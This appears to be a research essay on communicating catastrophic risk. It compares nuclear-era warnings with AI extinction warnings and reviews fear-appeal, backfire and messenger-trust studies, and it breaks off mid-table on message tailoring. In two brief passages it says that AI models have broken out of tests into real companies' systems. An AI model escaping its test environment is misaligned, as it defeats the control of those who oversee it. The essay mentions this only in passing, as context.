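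Outcomes are also harder to measure. CVS could count boosters within 30 days from its own records, but a national AI law passes or fails once, with no control group. Calls to representatives are probably the closest substitute. Suppose a text message raised the share of an advocacy group's supporters who call before a vote from 1% to 1.2%, about the same relative increase as in the CVS trial. The group would need to text about 43,000 people and leave out another 43,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

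## How did nuclear warnings work on governments and on the public?

In the late 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 15 risk experts and several groups of laypeople to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth. Slovic's results suggest that the two groups disagreed because they meant different things by "risk", rather than because the public was ignorant.

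The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. *Rating the Risks* (1979) reports that the experts' judgments followed those estimates so closely that the experts seemed to equate risk with annual deaths. The League members' judgments followed them only moderately. League members gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year but still ranked it as the riskiest item, apparently because they thought a disastrous year could kill a huge number of people.

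Slovic later found that laypeople's judgments of risk depend heavily on dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a hazard if they can't control it, didn't choose it and think it could kill many people at once. They find a hazard unfamiliar if it is new, hard to observe or slow to cause harm.

One technology might kill 100 people every year, while another might kill nobody for 99 years and 10,000 people in the hundredth. Both average 100 deaths a year. Someone who fears the second more hasn't made an arithmetic mistake, and telling them the average won't reassure them. Laypeople do get death rates wrong, and figures can correct those errors, but the League members already believed that nuclear power killed very few people in a normal year.

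Fifteen professional risk assessors can't represent experts in general. Their approach of looking up annual death tolls also doesn't work for a global nuclear war or for losing control of AI, because neither has one. So experts on these dangers have to imagine the worst case, as everyone else does.

### One finding, three audiences

Over a few months in late 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan, famous for his television series *Cosmos*, presented a new finding about nuclear war to the public, scientists and policymakers.

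The idea came partly from research on Mars. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived there in 1971, a global dust storm was warming the air and chilling the ground, and Sagan's group measured the effect. They later applied similar physics to nuclear war. Explosions at ground level throw up dust, and explosions over cities start fires. If enough dark smoke rises high enough, it absorbs so much sunlight that the surface becomes dark and cold, and crops fail even in countries that weren't bombed. Richard Turco, the study's lead author, called this "nuclear winter".

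*Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, ran Sagan's popular account on 30 October. It reached more than 10 million Americans, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. *Science* published the technical paper, *Nuclear winter*, on 23 December. That winter Sagan also wrote in *Foreign Affairs*, a journal for officials and foreign policy specialists, about what governments should do.

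| | *Parade* | *Science* (abstract) | *Foreign Affairs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold on land | −25°C in the main scenario | −15°C to −25°C in many simulated wars | A fall of about 40°C, or 30°C if winds spread the smoke |
| Human extinction | A "real possibility" | A "serious threat" to survivors | "Cannot be excluded" |
| Uncertainty | Effects could be milder or worse | Results "necessarily imprecise" | Lists what the model leaves out |
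| Remedy | No specific policy | None | Cut arsenals by more than 90% |

The popular version was not much more alarming than the technical one. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical article in an American libertarian magazine, gives the technical paper's figure for the main scenario as −23°C, close to *Parade*'s −25°C. Sagan also told *Parade* readers in *Nuclear Winter* (1983) that the group might have left out something important. But he didn't give them the assumptions they needed to judge the most surprising claim, that a small war could be nearly as bad as a large one.

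The main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons. In the small war, only 100 megatons exploded, all of them over cities. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, gave *Foreign Affairs* readers the assumptions about burning city centres in notes under a table. For each square kilometre, they work out as follows:

5,000-megaton war: 100,000 tonnes burned × 1.1% rising as smoke = 1,100 tonnes of smoke

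100-megaton war: 100,000 tonnes burned × 3.3% rising as smoke = 3,300 tonnes of smoke

So a burning city centre produced three times as much smoke in the small war as in the large one. The small war also had about half as many explosions over cities, with only a fiftieth of the megatons. There may have been good reasons for these choices, but anyone who read only *Parade* would have concluded that the size of a war hardly matters.

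Sagan also gave the two audiences different reasons to care. He asked *Parade* readers to resist the urge to stop thinking about nuclear war, and appealed to them to save the human family. In *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that a country launching a first strike would destroy itself even if nobody fired back, because the cold and dark would reach it within days or weeks. Even a general who cared only about his own country would have to take that seriously. Sagan expected policymakers to have an extra reason to resist the finding, since it might look like a rebuke to everyone who had helped build the arsenals.

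### Did publicity run ahead of review?

The organisers of a conference on the nuclear winter findings hired a public relations firm in April 1983 for a campaign that cost $100,000, according to *Reason*. The *Parade* article appeared 54 days before the *Science* paper, so the public heard the conclusion before most scientists could check the method. Powell, in a University of Chicago master's thesis, accuses the team of bypassing normal review and putting hype first. George Rathjens, an arms control specialist whom Sagan had thanked for help with the *Foreign Affairs* article, later called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public in his memory. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a critic's blog, collects this and similar verdicts.

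The charge is only partly fair. Almost 100 scientists had reviewed the results at a meeting in April, and *Science* had already accepted the paper when *Parade* came out. But the meeting was by invitation, and the wider field had not yet been able to read the paper, so Sagan was premature in telling *Parade* readers that scientists seemed to agree on the overall conclusion.

Critics also had good scientific objections. The model treated smoke as an even layer that appeared all at once, and it took little account of the heat stored in the oceans. Sagan acknowledged in *Foreign Affairs* that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30%, but he left this correction out of his later discussion to provide "a small margin of safety". That made his case easy to attack in a public argument about how cold the world would get, although such a margin would be sensible in engineering.

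The warning about extinction has held up much less well than the warning about the climate. Later models predicted less extreme cold, and in 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the most apocalyptic conclusions had become very improbable. But according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), the large studies of the 1980s still predicted that a major war would cause catastrophic cooling. In June 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the effects can't be predicted with confidence, largely because researchers disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to affect the climate.

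Ross also points out that university researchers have mostly supported the finding, while researchers at the American nuclear weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Edward Teller, the best-known physicist at one of those laboratories, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Sagan's fame probably made such attacks more effective, because people came to associate the work of five scientists with one celebrity.

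Governments heard Sagan's warning about nuclear winter, and it changed what officials were willing to say about the danger, but not what they wanted to do about it. Soviet scientists reported similar results, and Sagan and Teller both testified before Congress. By March 1985 the Pentagon had accepted that a nuclear winter was possible, but it argued that this strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, which it already favoured. *Reason* similarly argued that the finding called for more accurate weapons that could spare cities. Sagan had predicted in *Foreign Affairs* that his results would lead to calls for such weapons.

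Smithsonian magazine reports that in 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. This is some evidence that Sagan's warnings affected Gorbachev, although politicians have many reasons to compliment a famous American at a summit.

### A demand that fits on a badge

Antinuclear campaigners welcomed the study. Randall Kehler, national coordinator of the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, said the study "cannot be written off as the rhetoric of antinuke activists" (Time, *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*). By then the campaign had been building public support for several years with hardly any technical language.

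In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, drafted the nuclear freeze campaign's demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A volunteer could explain that on a doorstep in ten seconds. Build-Down, a rival proposal in Congress, was more complicated. It would have let each side modernise its missiles if it gave up more warheads than it put on new missiles, and many versions also required both sides to cut their totals by about 5% a year.

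By 1982, polls found that as many as eight in ten Americans supported the simple demand for a freeze, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Just as many suspected that the Soviet Union would cheat. If both figures came from the same sample, at least six in ten people held both views. Opponents could therefore argue that the Soviet Union would cheat, which many of the freeze's supporters already suspected.

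Specialists had several objections to a nuclear freeze. Satellites could count missile silos but couldn't easily confirm that a factory had stopped making warheads. The Reagan administration believed that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would keep it there. Reason objected that a freeze would preserve older Soviet weapons, which it considered the most likely to cause a nuclear winter.

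A freeze would also have left all the existing weapons in place. Sagan estimated that very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads could trigger a nuclear winter, and the two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic ones. He supported a freeze as a first step because it would stop the arsenals growing and block new weapons that made a first strike more tempting. The leading freeze resolution in Congress would have added annual percentage cuts. Cutting the remaining warheads by 5% each year would take about 43 years to reach 2,000, and cutting them by 10% would take about 21. None of this was on the badge, so a supporter could reasonably have assumed that a freeze would make the world safe much sooner.

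The nuclear freeze movement won many votes but did not get a freeze. In November 1982, freeze proposals passed in eight of the nine states that voted on them. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that October, and neither superpower froze its arsenal. In 1984 Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states. Most Americans agreed with the campaign, but too few cared more about the freeze than about the economy or their party.

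The movement may still have made Reagan more eager to negotiate. It is hard to know how much, because the 1987 treaty that abolished a class of missiles also depended on Gorbachev, who had come to power two years earlier.

### 100 million viewers

On 20 November 1983, three weeks after Sagan's article appeared in *Parade*, the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a film that follows people in Kansas and Missouri through a nuclear attack. About 100 million people watched it, according to Overpeck. David Craig, a television producer who wrote a book about the film, argues in GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) that fiction reached far more people than news programmes about the arms race could.

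ABC wanted the film to look apolitical. Its makers turned down the Defense Department's help because officials insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war. Few people on either side of the nuclear debate believed the film was neutral. Freeze groups obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties, while supporters of Reagan's policies feared that the film would frighten the public into opposing those policies. Both sides expected a large shift in opinion.

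Predictions that the television film *The Day After* would transform public opinion were mostly wrong. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone before and after the broadcast, on the same evening, and found that the film did not transform views about nuclear war or defence. They also found no sign of a surge in activism in the number of people who contacted the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups. The one surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan. ABC had followed the film with an interview with his secretary of state, George Shultz, so later respondents may have been reacting partly to him.

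A second study found larger changes by asking different questions. For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) interviewed people at home two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards. By the second interview, nuclear war was more salient to them, they thought they were less likely to survive one, and they had less desire to survive it. They also felt less able to help prevent a war through politics, yet more of them intended to try, especially those who had watched the film.

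The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A film can make people think about nuclear war more often without changing their minds about missiles. Up to eight in ten people already supported a freeze, so support also had little room to grow. Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents said they intended to act, but Crossen and colleagues counted contacts with politicians and campaigners and found no surge.

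Neither study had a proper control group. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in people who hadn't watched the film, and they attribute this to the controversy around it. Other news could also have caused these changes, since the American invasion of Grenada and the arrival of new missiles in Europe fell within a few weeks of the broadcast. Comparing viewers with non-viewers doesn't isolate the film's effect. If concern rose by 10 points among viewers and 8 among everyone else, the film's effect might be only 2 points, or it might be close to 10 if the publicity had frightened the people who didn't watch.

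### What Reagan wrote down

Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 10 October, more than a month before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". The entry is unusually good evidence of a leader's reaction because he wrote it privately and at the time.

The evidence that the film changed Reagan's policy is much weaker. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Reagan did sound more conciliatory towards the Soviet Union in a speech in January 1984. But the Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and in November the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for the start of an attack. Reagan had also said long before 1983 that he wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons.

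In the same diary entry, he concluded that America must do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent a nuclear war. That conclusion was compatible with supporting the arms build-up. The United States began delivering new Pershing II missiles to West Germany within days of the broadcast.

One leader's response can show that a kind of message is able to affect someone in power, which matters if advisers insist that presidents are immune to it. It can't show how the next president would react, or what Reagan would have done if he had skipped the film. An advocate might still rationally spend a lot to reach a single president, because one person with that much power can matter more than millions of viewers, but the president's power isn't evidence that the message works.

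### Newer experiments

Modern researchers have tested nuclear warnings using control groups, though mostly with the public. For *Public Awareness of Nuclear Winter and Implications for Escalation Control* (2023), Paul Ingram of the University of Cambridge surveyed 3,000 people in Britain and the United States. Few had heard much about nuclear winter. A random half saw infographics about its effects, and then everyone read fictional news reports of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. Among those who saw the infographics, support for nuclear retaliation was 16% lower in the United States and 13% lower in Britain.

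These are relative differences. Fewer than one in five people supported retaliation initially, so a 16% reduction is only about 3 percentage points. With roughly 750 people in each American group, the margin of error is about 4 points, so chance could explain the result in either country alone. Similar falls in both countries make a real effect more likely. Such an effect would also be more useful than a change in worry, because it concerns what people want their government to do in a crisis.

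The public also hears from governments that want it to reject a warning. In 2017 most of the world's countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the United States government opposed. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), by Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons, tested the effect of that opposition on 1,219 Americans. Both the government's arguments and cues about other people's views could turn respondents against the treaty. Sagan's campaign also faced government arguments and cues about what other people thought.

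Ingram's infographics might work about as well on politicians, since Kertzer seldom detected a difference between elites and the public in paired experiments, but nobody seems to have tested this. A test would be feasible, because Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco got members of the German parliament to answer the same questions about nuclear weapons as German citizens for *Elite-Public Gaps in Attitudes to Nuclear Weapons* (2022). That survey compared existing views, not responses to a warning. Even if all of the roughly 700 members took part in a randomized test, and opinion among them was evenly split, the test could reliably detect only an effect of about 11 points or more, whereas Ingram's was about 3.

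### Does AI need its own *The Day After*?

Some people who worry about AI want a similar national event. In their 2023 talk *The A.I. Dilemma*, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, cited *The Day After* and the televised debate that followed it as a model.

One objection to comparing this film with one about AI is that viewers in 1983 already knew what nuclear war was. Hiroshima had been bombed 38 years earlier, so most people over 45 could remember it, and the Cuban missile crisis was only 21 years in the past. In a late 1981 poll that Overpeck cites, three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. The film didn't have to convince anyone that the bombs existed or could destroy Kansas City. A film about AI would first have to explain how software could kill people, and viewers might see it as science fiction like *The Terminator*.

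This objection has weakened in 2026, now that AI models have broken out of tests and into real companies' systems, and most Americans tell pollsters that AI poses at least a moderate risk to humanity. But those incidents didn't kill anybody, and a film-maker would still have to invent most of the steps from a hacked company to a burned city.

Living memory may also be one reason *The Day After* changed so few opinions, because viewers already believed its message. An AI film might change more minds because more people remain to be convinced, provided viewers found the story credible.

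The actions open to viewers afterwards may matter more. In 1983 two governments owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, and the freeze campaign had local groups, a one-line demand and viewing parties ready on the night of the broadcast. Even then, Crossen and colleagues found no rush to join the campaign.

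## Why do framings made for elites fail or backfire with the public?

When framings made for elites fail with the public, they usually have no detectable effect, or they improve one outcome and worsen another. They seldom push the public in the opposite direction. At least six explanations are plausible, and the evidence about AI supports some much better than others.

### How common is backfire?

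In 1979 the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper showed students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Supporters reported becoming more supportive, and opponents more opposed. The experiment helped convince many researchers that unwelcome evidence makes people hold their existing views more strongly.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, point out that nobody can observe such a reversal in one person, because the same person can't both read the evidence and not read it. Researchers can only compare the averages of groups that did and didn't read it, ideally among people who start out opposed, since they should resist most.

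Three experiments tested how Americans respond to evidence on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. The first surveyed 2,122 people soon after a mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016, when both sides had good reason to be defensive. No group in any experiment moved reliably away from the evidence. In the death penalty experiment, each piece of evidence against the penalty made its supporters about 0.33 scale points less supportive. Opponents who read evidence in favour barely changed their views, according to *Errata*, a later list of corrections that left the conclusions unchanged.

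Averages can hide some backlash. If a warning persuades 15 readers in every 100 and repels 5, the average shows only the net gain of 10. Such a split would usually push opinions further apart, but Guess and Coppock found no wider spread in the gun control experiment.

The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested factual corrections on a larger scale, eventually covering 10,100 people and 52 issues. Guess and Coppock report that Wood and Porter ran 36 versions of an earlier experiment in which a correction had backfired, and only one version backfired. Chance alone would produce about one significant backfire in 36 tests even if the corrections did nothing. Porter and Wood told Poynter (2016) that people across the political spectrum were "happy to move, at least some of the way".

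*Processing political misinformation* recounts a well-known case in which a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq backfired among conservatives in 2005 but not in 2006. Other reported backfires also involve particular groups. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* cites a finding that information about the scientific consensus on climate change backfired among strong supporters of free markets. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports signs of a backfire among left-wing participants, but warns that poor measurement or participants' guesses about the study's aims could explain them.

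True backfire seems to be rare, at least when the message is factual. Much more often, the message just has a weak effect. People often keep relying on false information after a correction, according to *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*. Trade-offs are common too. A gloomy climate message increased sharing but reduced tree planting, and openness about a vaccine's drawbacks lowered acceptance but raised trust.

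Experiments on AI fit this pattern. The catastrophe headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested moved beliefs slightly in the intended direction, and no controlled experiment seems to have found an extinction warning that turned the public against AI safety. The clearest danger is that people become more willing to build AI weapons when they imagine another country building them.

### What people say when they reject the extinction statement

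In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could contain several reasons.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
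| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |

The 36% who put other problems first were only about 11% of the whole sample. The science fiction group was about ten people, a strikingly small number given how much advocates have worried about sounding like a science fiction film.

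The statement may have prompted the most common objection, because agreeing with it means ranking AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could reject that ranking and still want strict rules for AI companies. Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half mentioned other priorities, compared with 28% of the older half, and many comments named climate change.

Rethink Priorities warns that these stated reasons may be rationalizations. A person who finds the idea absurd might mention climate change because it sounds more considered than "I just don't believe it". If an advocate answered that objection, the person would raise another.

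An experiment could help show whether the statement's comparison to pandemics and nuclear war really put people off or was just an excuse for disagreeing. Researchers could show a random half of a sample the statement without the comparison. If the comparison put people off, agreement should be higher in that half, by up to about 11 points. If agreement is the same in both halves, this objection probably didn't drive people's answers.

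### Unfamiliar terms

A warning about "recursive self-improvement" can't persuade someone who doesn't know what the term means. If people don't understand a framing, it should have no effect on them rather than backfire, and plain wording should help most among those who know least about AI.

Researchers could test whether vocabulary is the main obstacle to public support by giving people the same claim in technical or plain words, then measuring understanding and support. If the plain version improved understanding but not support, the main obstacle would be something else. Reinsberg and colleagues found roughly this pattern with climate terms.

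Extinction came last in the Seismic Foundation's ranking, and difficult vocabulary is a poor explanation because "extinction" is an ordinary word. Misunderstanding of the technology may matter more. Some people who rejected the 2023 statement thought that AI can do only what humans program it to do, or that it would need emotions to be dangerous. They understood the wording of the warning, so a plainer sentence wouldn't correct these beliefs, though an account of a model breaking out of a test might.

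### Fear without a way to act

In the extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to frightening messages, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or unlikely, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it.

People who are confident on both counts try to reduce the danger, while those who aren't try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or playing down the threat. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* calls these responses "danger control" and "fear control". A person who hears that AI could kill everyone may stop listening because they see nothing useful they can do.

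*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when they came with strong reassurance about the recommended action. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. The effects below are in standard deviations and combine attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

| Fear appeals | Average effect | Samples |
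|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 248 |
| With a statement that the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 92 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |
| Tested on university students | 0.34 | 145 |
| Tested on the general population | 0.14 | 45 |

An effect of 0.29 means the average person who saw the frightening message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages without any reassurance still worked, contrary to the strongest version of the theory, in which they backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message that reliably backfired. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

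*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) looked separately at telling people that an action works and telling them that they can do it. Messages that said the action works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't. Telling people they could do it made no detectable difference. This is a problem for AI campaigns, which can easily help people email a representative but have much more trouble showing that the email will reduce the risk.

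These averages may not apply well to AI. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied concerned health. Those about the environment or society had an average effect of only 0.06, although Tannenbaum and colleagues put it at 0.24 in an overlapping set of studies. Behaviour is also harder to change, or at least less often measured. Only one of the 54 articles reviewed in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* measured behaviour, and that article found no difference in tetanus vaccinations. An earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok found no significant effect of fear appeals on behaviour, but it included only eight comparisons. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work.

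A good test for AI would vary the warning and the action separately. One group would read about extinction, another about a campaign that had changed a law, a third would read both, and a fourth neither. If news of the campaign helped just as much without the warning, that would mean people needed hope rather than a remedy for fear. Until someone runs such a test, this explanation is plausible for AI but rests mostly on health research.

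### Do reminders of death put people off?

Trippenbach and colleagues propose a different problem with fear, "mortality avoidance," in which people push away thoughts of death and reject the extinction message along with them. Terror management theory, the best-known theory in this area, holds that reminders of death make people defend their culture's values.

*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the standard test. Some participants write about their own death and others about a neutral topic such as watching television. After a distraction, they rate an essay that praises or criticises their country. Thoughts of death should make people favour an essay that praises their country.

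Such reminders do bring death to mind. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from about 3,400 people at 22 laboratories, who wrote about either death or dental pain and then completed word puzzles. Those who wrote about death produced more death-related words, such as "coffin" for "COFF _ _". The effect was stronger when there was no delay before the puzzles.

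It is much less clear that these thoughts change anyone's opinions. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) tested 2,220 participants in 21 laboratories and could not reproduce a classic 1994 result "under any conditions". Most analyses in Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* gave evidence against the effect. Treger and colleagues also failed to find it, although they say online recruitment may have contributed.

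Publication bias may explain why the older literature looked stronger. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, pooled studies that combined death reminders with social norms. The average effect was 0.34, but corrections for bias reduced it to between −0.36 and 0.15.

Tannenbaum and colleagues provide a more direct test of Seismic's claim, because 89 of their 248 samples saw a message that mentioned death. They found that these messages persuaded people overall, but found no support for terror management theory's predictions about when such messages should do better or worse.

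The figures from Tannenbaum and colleagues do not rule out mortality avoidance. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for other messages. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat these effects as equal because their confidence intervals overlap. But intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant, and the gap of 0.18 is larger than its margin of error of about 0.15. Mentioning death may therefore weaken a message at first. But the studies also differed in topic and audience, and this is one of many comparisons, so the gap could have another cause or be due to chance.

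The Seismic ranking is also a problem for this explanation. If people simply rejected thoughts of death, the messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly too.

### Distrust of the messenger

People may reject a warning because of who gives it. If so, the same text should be more persuasive coming from another speaker, mainly among people who distrust the original one. An experiment could test this by changing only the speaker's name and job title.

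In an experiment published by Fukada in 1975 and included in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, women read a message about getting tested for syphilis. The message came from a more or less credible source, with or without reassurance about the test. The table shows the effect of a frightening version in standard deviations.

| | Less credible source | More credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Without reassurance | −0.19 | 0.58 |
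| With reassurance | 0.31 | 0.89 |

Both features seem to have helped, and the message did best with both. Each figure comes from 76 women and has a margin of error of about 0.45, so the −0.19 is not good evidence of a backfire. Results on how much credibility matters vary across the other studies in the collection. In one from 2012, the more credible source raised the effect from 0.06 to 0.25, but in a smaller one from 2008, the effect was 0.25 with the more credible source and 0.41 with the less credible one. In the experiments in *Processing political misinformation*, the source of a correction mattered less than the researchers expected.

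The best evidence on AI comes from dial tests by Engagious, in which company leaders' warnings persuaded liberals but not conservatives. The tests had no control group. Replacing the executives with scientists may not solve the problem. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 Americans in October 2025 found that AI was not a polarized issue, but that Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to look after the public's interests. Distrust of the messenger therefore plausibly explains some failures, especially among conservatives, but no one has isolated its effect.

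### Conflict with identity or party

Even a trusted speaker can fail to persuade people if accepting the message would put them at odds with their own side. A Republican might believe a warning from a Republican senator but still resist it if the remedy is a large federal agency. If this explanation is right, the same message should move the parties in different directions. Of the mechanisms in this section, this one is the most likely to produce a true reversal. Guess and Coppock cite research in which party cues had this effect.

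Researchers could distinguish this from distrust of the messenger by keeping the speaker neutral and varying the remedy. For example, some conservatives could read that the answer to AI risk is a new regulator, and others that companies should pay for any damage they cause. If support for action depended on the remedy, people would be objecting to what the message asked them to accept rather than to who delivered it.

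There is still little evidence on AI risk for the party-loyalty explanation. Conservatives in the Engagious groups disliked "more regulation" but accepted specific safety measures, as we would expect if party loyalty mattered. However, party loyalty can't explain why extinction ranked low among most groups of Americans. It could matter more if liberals and conservatives keep growing apart on AI risk.

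### Remoteness from personal life

People can accept that a danger is real and still put it behind rent, work and their children's safety. If this explanation is right, a message will raise belief in the risk without raising its priority. This explanation fits the AI evidence better than the other five. People who rejected the extinction statement most often said that other problems mattered more, and more than a fifth said AI wasn't a threat yet. The Seismic ranking and Jain's poll of voters also support it.

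But a risk can seem remote for reasons other than timing. Menon and Zhang's forecasts of earlier transformative AI didn't significantly change policy views, perhaps because people still couldn't picture how it would affect them.

In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, messages that stressed only people's own vulnerability had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.23 for those that stressed only how severe the harm was, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference. The data also include a 1965 experiment by Powell, in which a threat to men's families had an effect of 0.84, a threat to the nation had almost none, and a threat to the listener had one of −0.52. Each figure comes from fewer than 30 men, so this is at most a hint that "it could hurt your children" works differently from "it could hurt you".

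A better experiment would describe the same AI failure but vary its location (a local hospital or a distant country) and its date (next year or 2050). Researchers would then ask participants how likely such a failure is and how AI ranks against other issues. If the local version raised AI's ranking but not the perceived likelihood of failure, people already believed the warning and needed a reason to care.

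### Resentment of pressure

Someone who feels pushed may refuse in order to assert their independence, which psychologists call reactance. A listener told "You must act now or your children will die" can object to both the claim and the order. Reactance theory predicts that listeners will get angry at the speaker and become less willing to do what the speaker asks, even if they come to believe more strongly in the danger.

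According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach found in 1953 that frightening messages could make people inattentive, aggressive towards the communicator, or keen to avoid the topic. In their 1954 study, which Tannenbaum and colleagues include in their collection, the more anxious participants moved away from the recommendation by 0.68 standard deviations. This is one of the clearer reversals in the collection, but it can't show whether those participants resented the pressure or wanted to escape the fear.

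Researchers could separate the effect of the frightening facts from the effect of the order to act by keeping the facts the same and changing only the request, from "you must call your senator" to "you may want to call your senator, but it's up to you". If people responded better to the softer wording, the order was the problem.

There is almost no evidence that AI warnings provoke reactance, or resistance to feeling pressured. None of the reasons Rethink Priorities lists is a complaint about pressure, but its respondents had only read a statement, and nobody had ordered them to do anything. A campaign that texts people repeatedly before a vote would be a fairer test.

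### Why the same features may help with elites

Several features that weaken a message with the public could strengthen it with policymakers and experts. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have given the same AI warning to both audiences in an experiment.

The simplest reason is that the audiences differ in background knowledge. Using a technical term with a machine-learning researcher can save time and show that the speaker knows the subject. Knowledge also makes people harder to impress, so a vague claim about superintelligence might do worse with researchers than with anyone else.

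Power to act may matter more. A minister who hears a frightening forecast can order a review, while a citizen can only ask for one. The extended parallel process model therefore predicts that the minister is more likely to face the danger. But holding office doesn't guarantee this. The parliamentarian who asked García Martínez what he could do about the danger, for example, needed to know that an action would work, just as the public does.

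Meetings also give advocates time to answer a legislator who objects that AI isn't a threat yet or that programmers control it. Most people who see a headline get no such conversation. Professional duty can also make a remote danger part of someone's job. A defence official has to plan for unlikely disasters, but a nurse or bus driver doesn't. Duty isn't always enough, though, as the congressional staffers who left AI risk to others showed.

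Advocates can easily mistake the effect of the setting for an effect of the audience. Suppose a warning raises support by 12 points among legislators in a half-hour meeting and by 2 points among citizens who read a headline. If citizens would also move by 12 points after a half-hour meeting, the meeting explains the whole gap, and the framing is no better suited to elites than to the public. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to randomly assign members of each audience to either the headline or the meeting.

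These are the conditions under which a message about AI risk is most likely to fail with the public:

| Condition | Likely failure | Support from evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The harm seems distant or less urgent than other problems | People believe the warning but don't make it a priority | Strongest of the six explanations, though mostly from surveys and rankings |
| People don't know the terms, or think AI can only follow its programming | No detectable effect | Some, from the reasons people give for disagreeing |
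| The audience distrusts the speaker | The message works only with some groups | Some, from dial tests without a control group |
| The message frightens people but offers no action that seems to work | Worry without action | Mostly indirect, from health and climate research |
| The message or its remedy conflicts with party loyalty | The parties move apart, and one side may move the wrong way | Weak so far |
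| The message orders people to act | Refusal, or anger at the speaker | Almost none |
| The message makes a rival country look threatening | More worry about AI, but also more support for building it | Some, from a survey question about AI weapons |

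## Should advocates tell policymakers and the public different things?

Tailoring a message to each audience probably helps if advocates know which version works on whom, but at present they mostly don't. The argument for tailoring is that the audiences differ in what they know and what they can do. The arguments for a single message, which ControlAI recommends, are that elites and the public often respond alike, that anything said to one soon reaches the other, and that the campaign has only one message to test.

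### How much does tailoring add?

Tailoring adds something only if the audiences differ in which message works best:

gain from tailoring = average effect of each audience's best message − average effect of the best single message

Suppose two messages raise support for a safety law by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Message | Public | Legislators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +5 | +3 | +4 |
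| National security | +2 | +4 | +3 |

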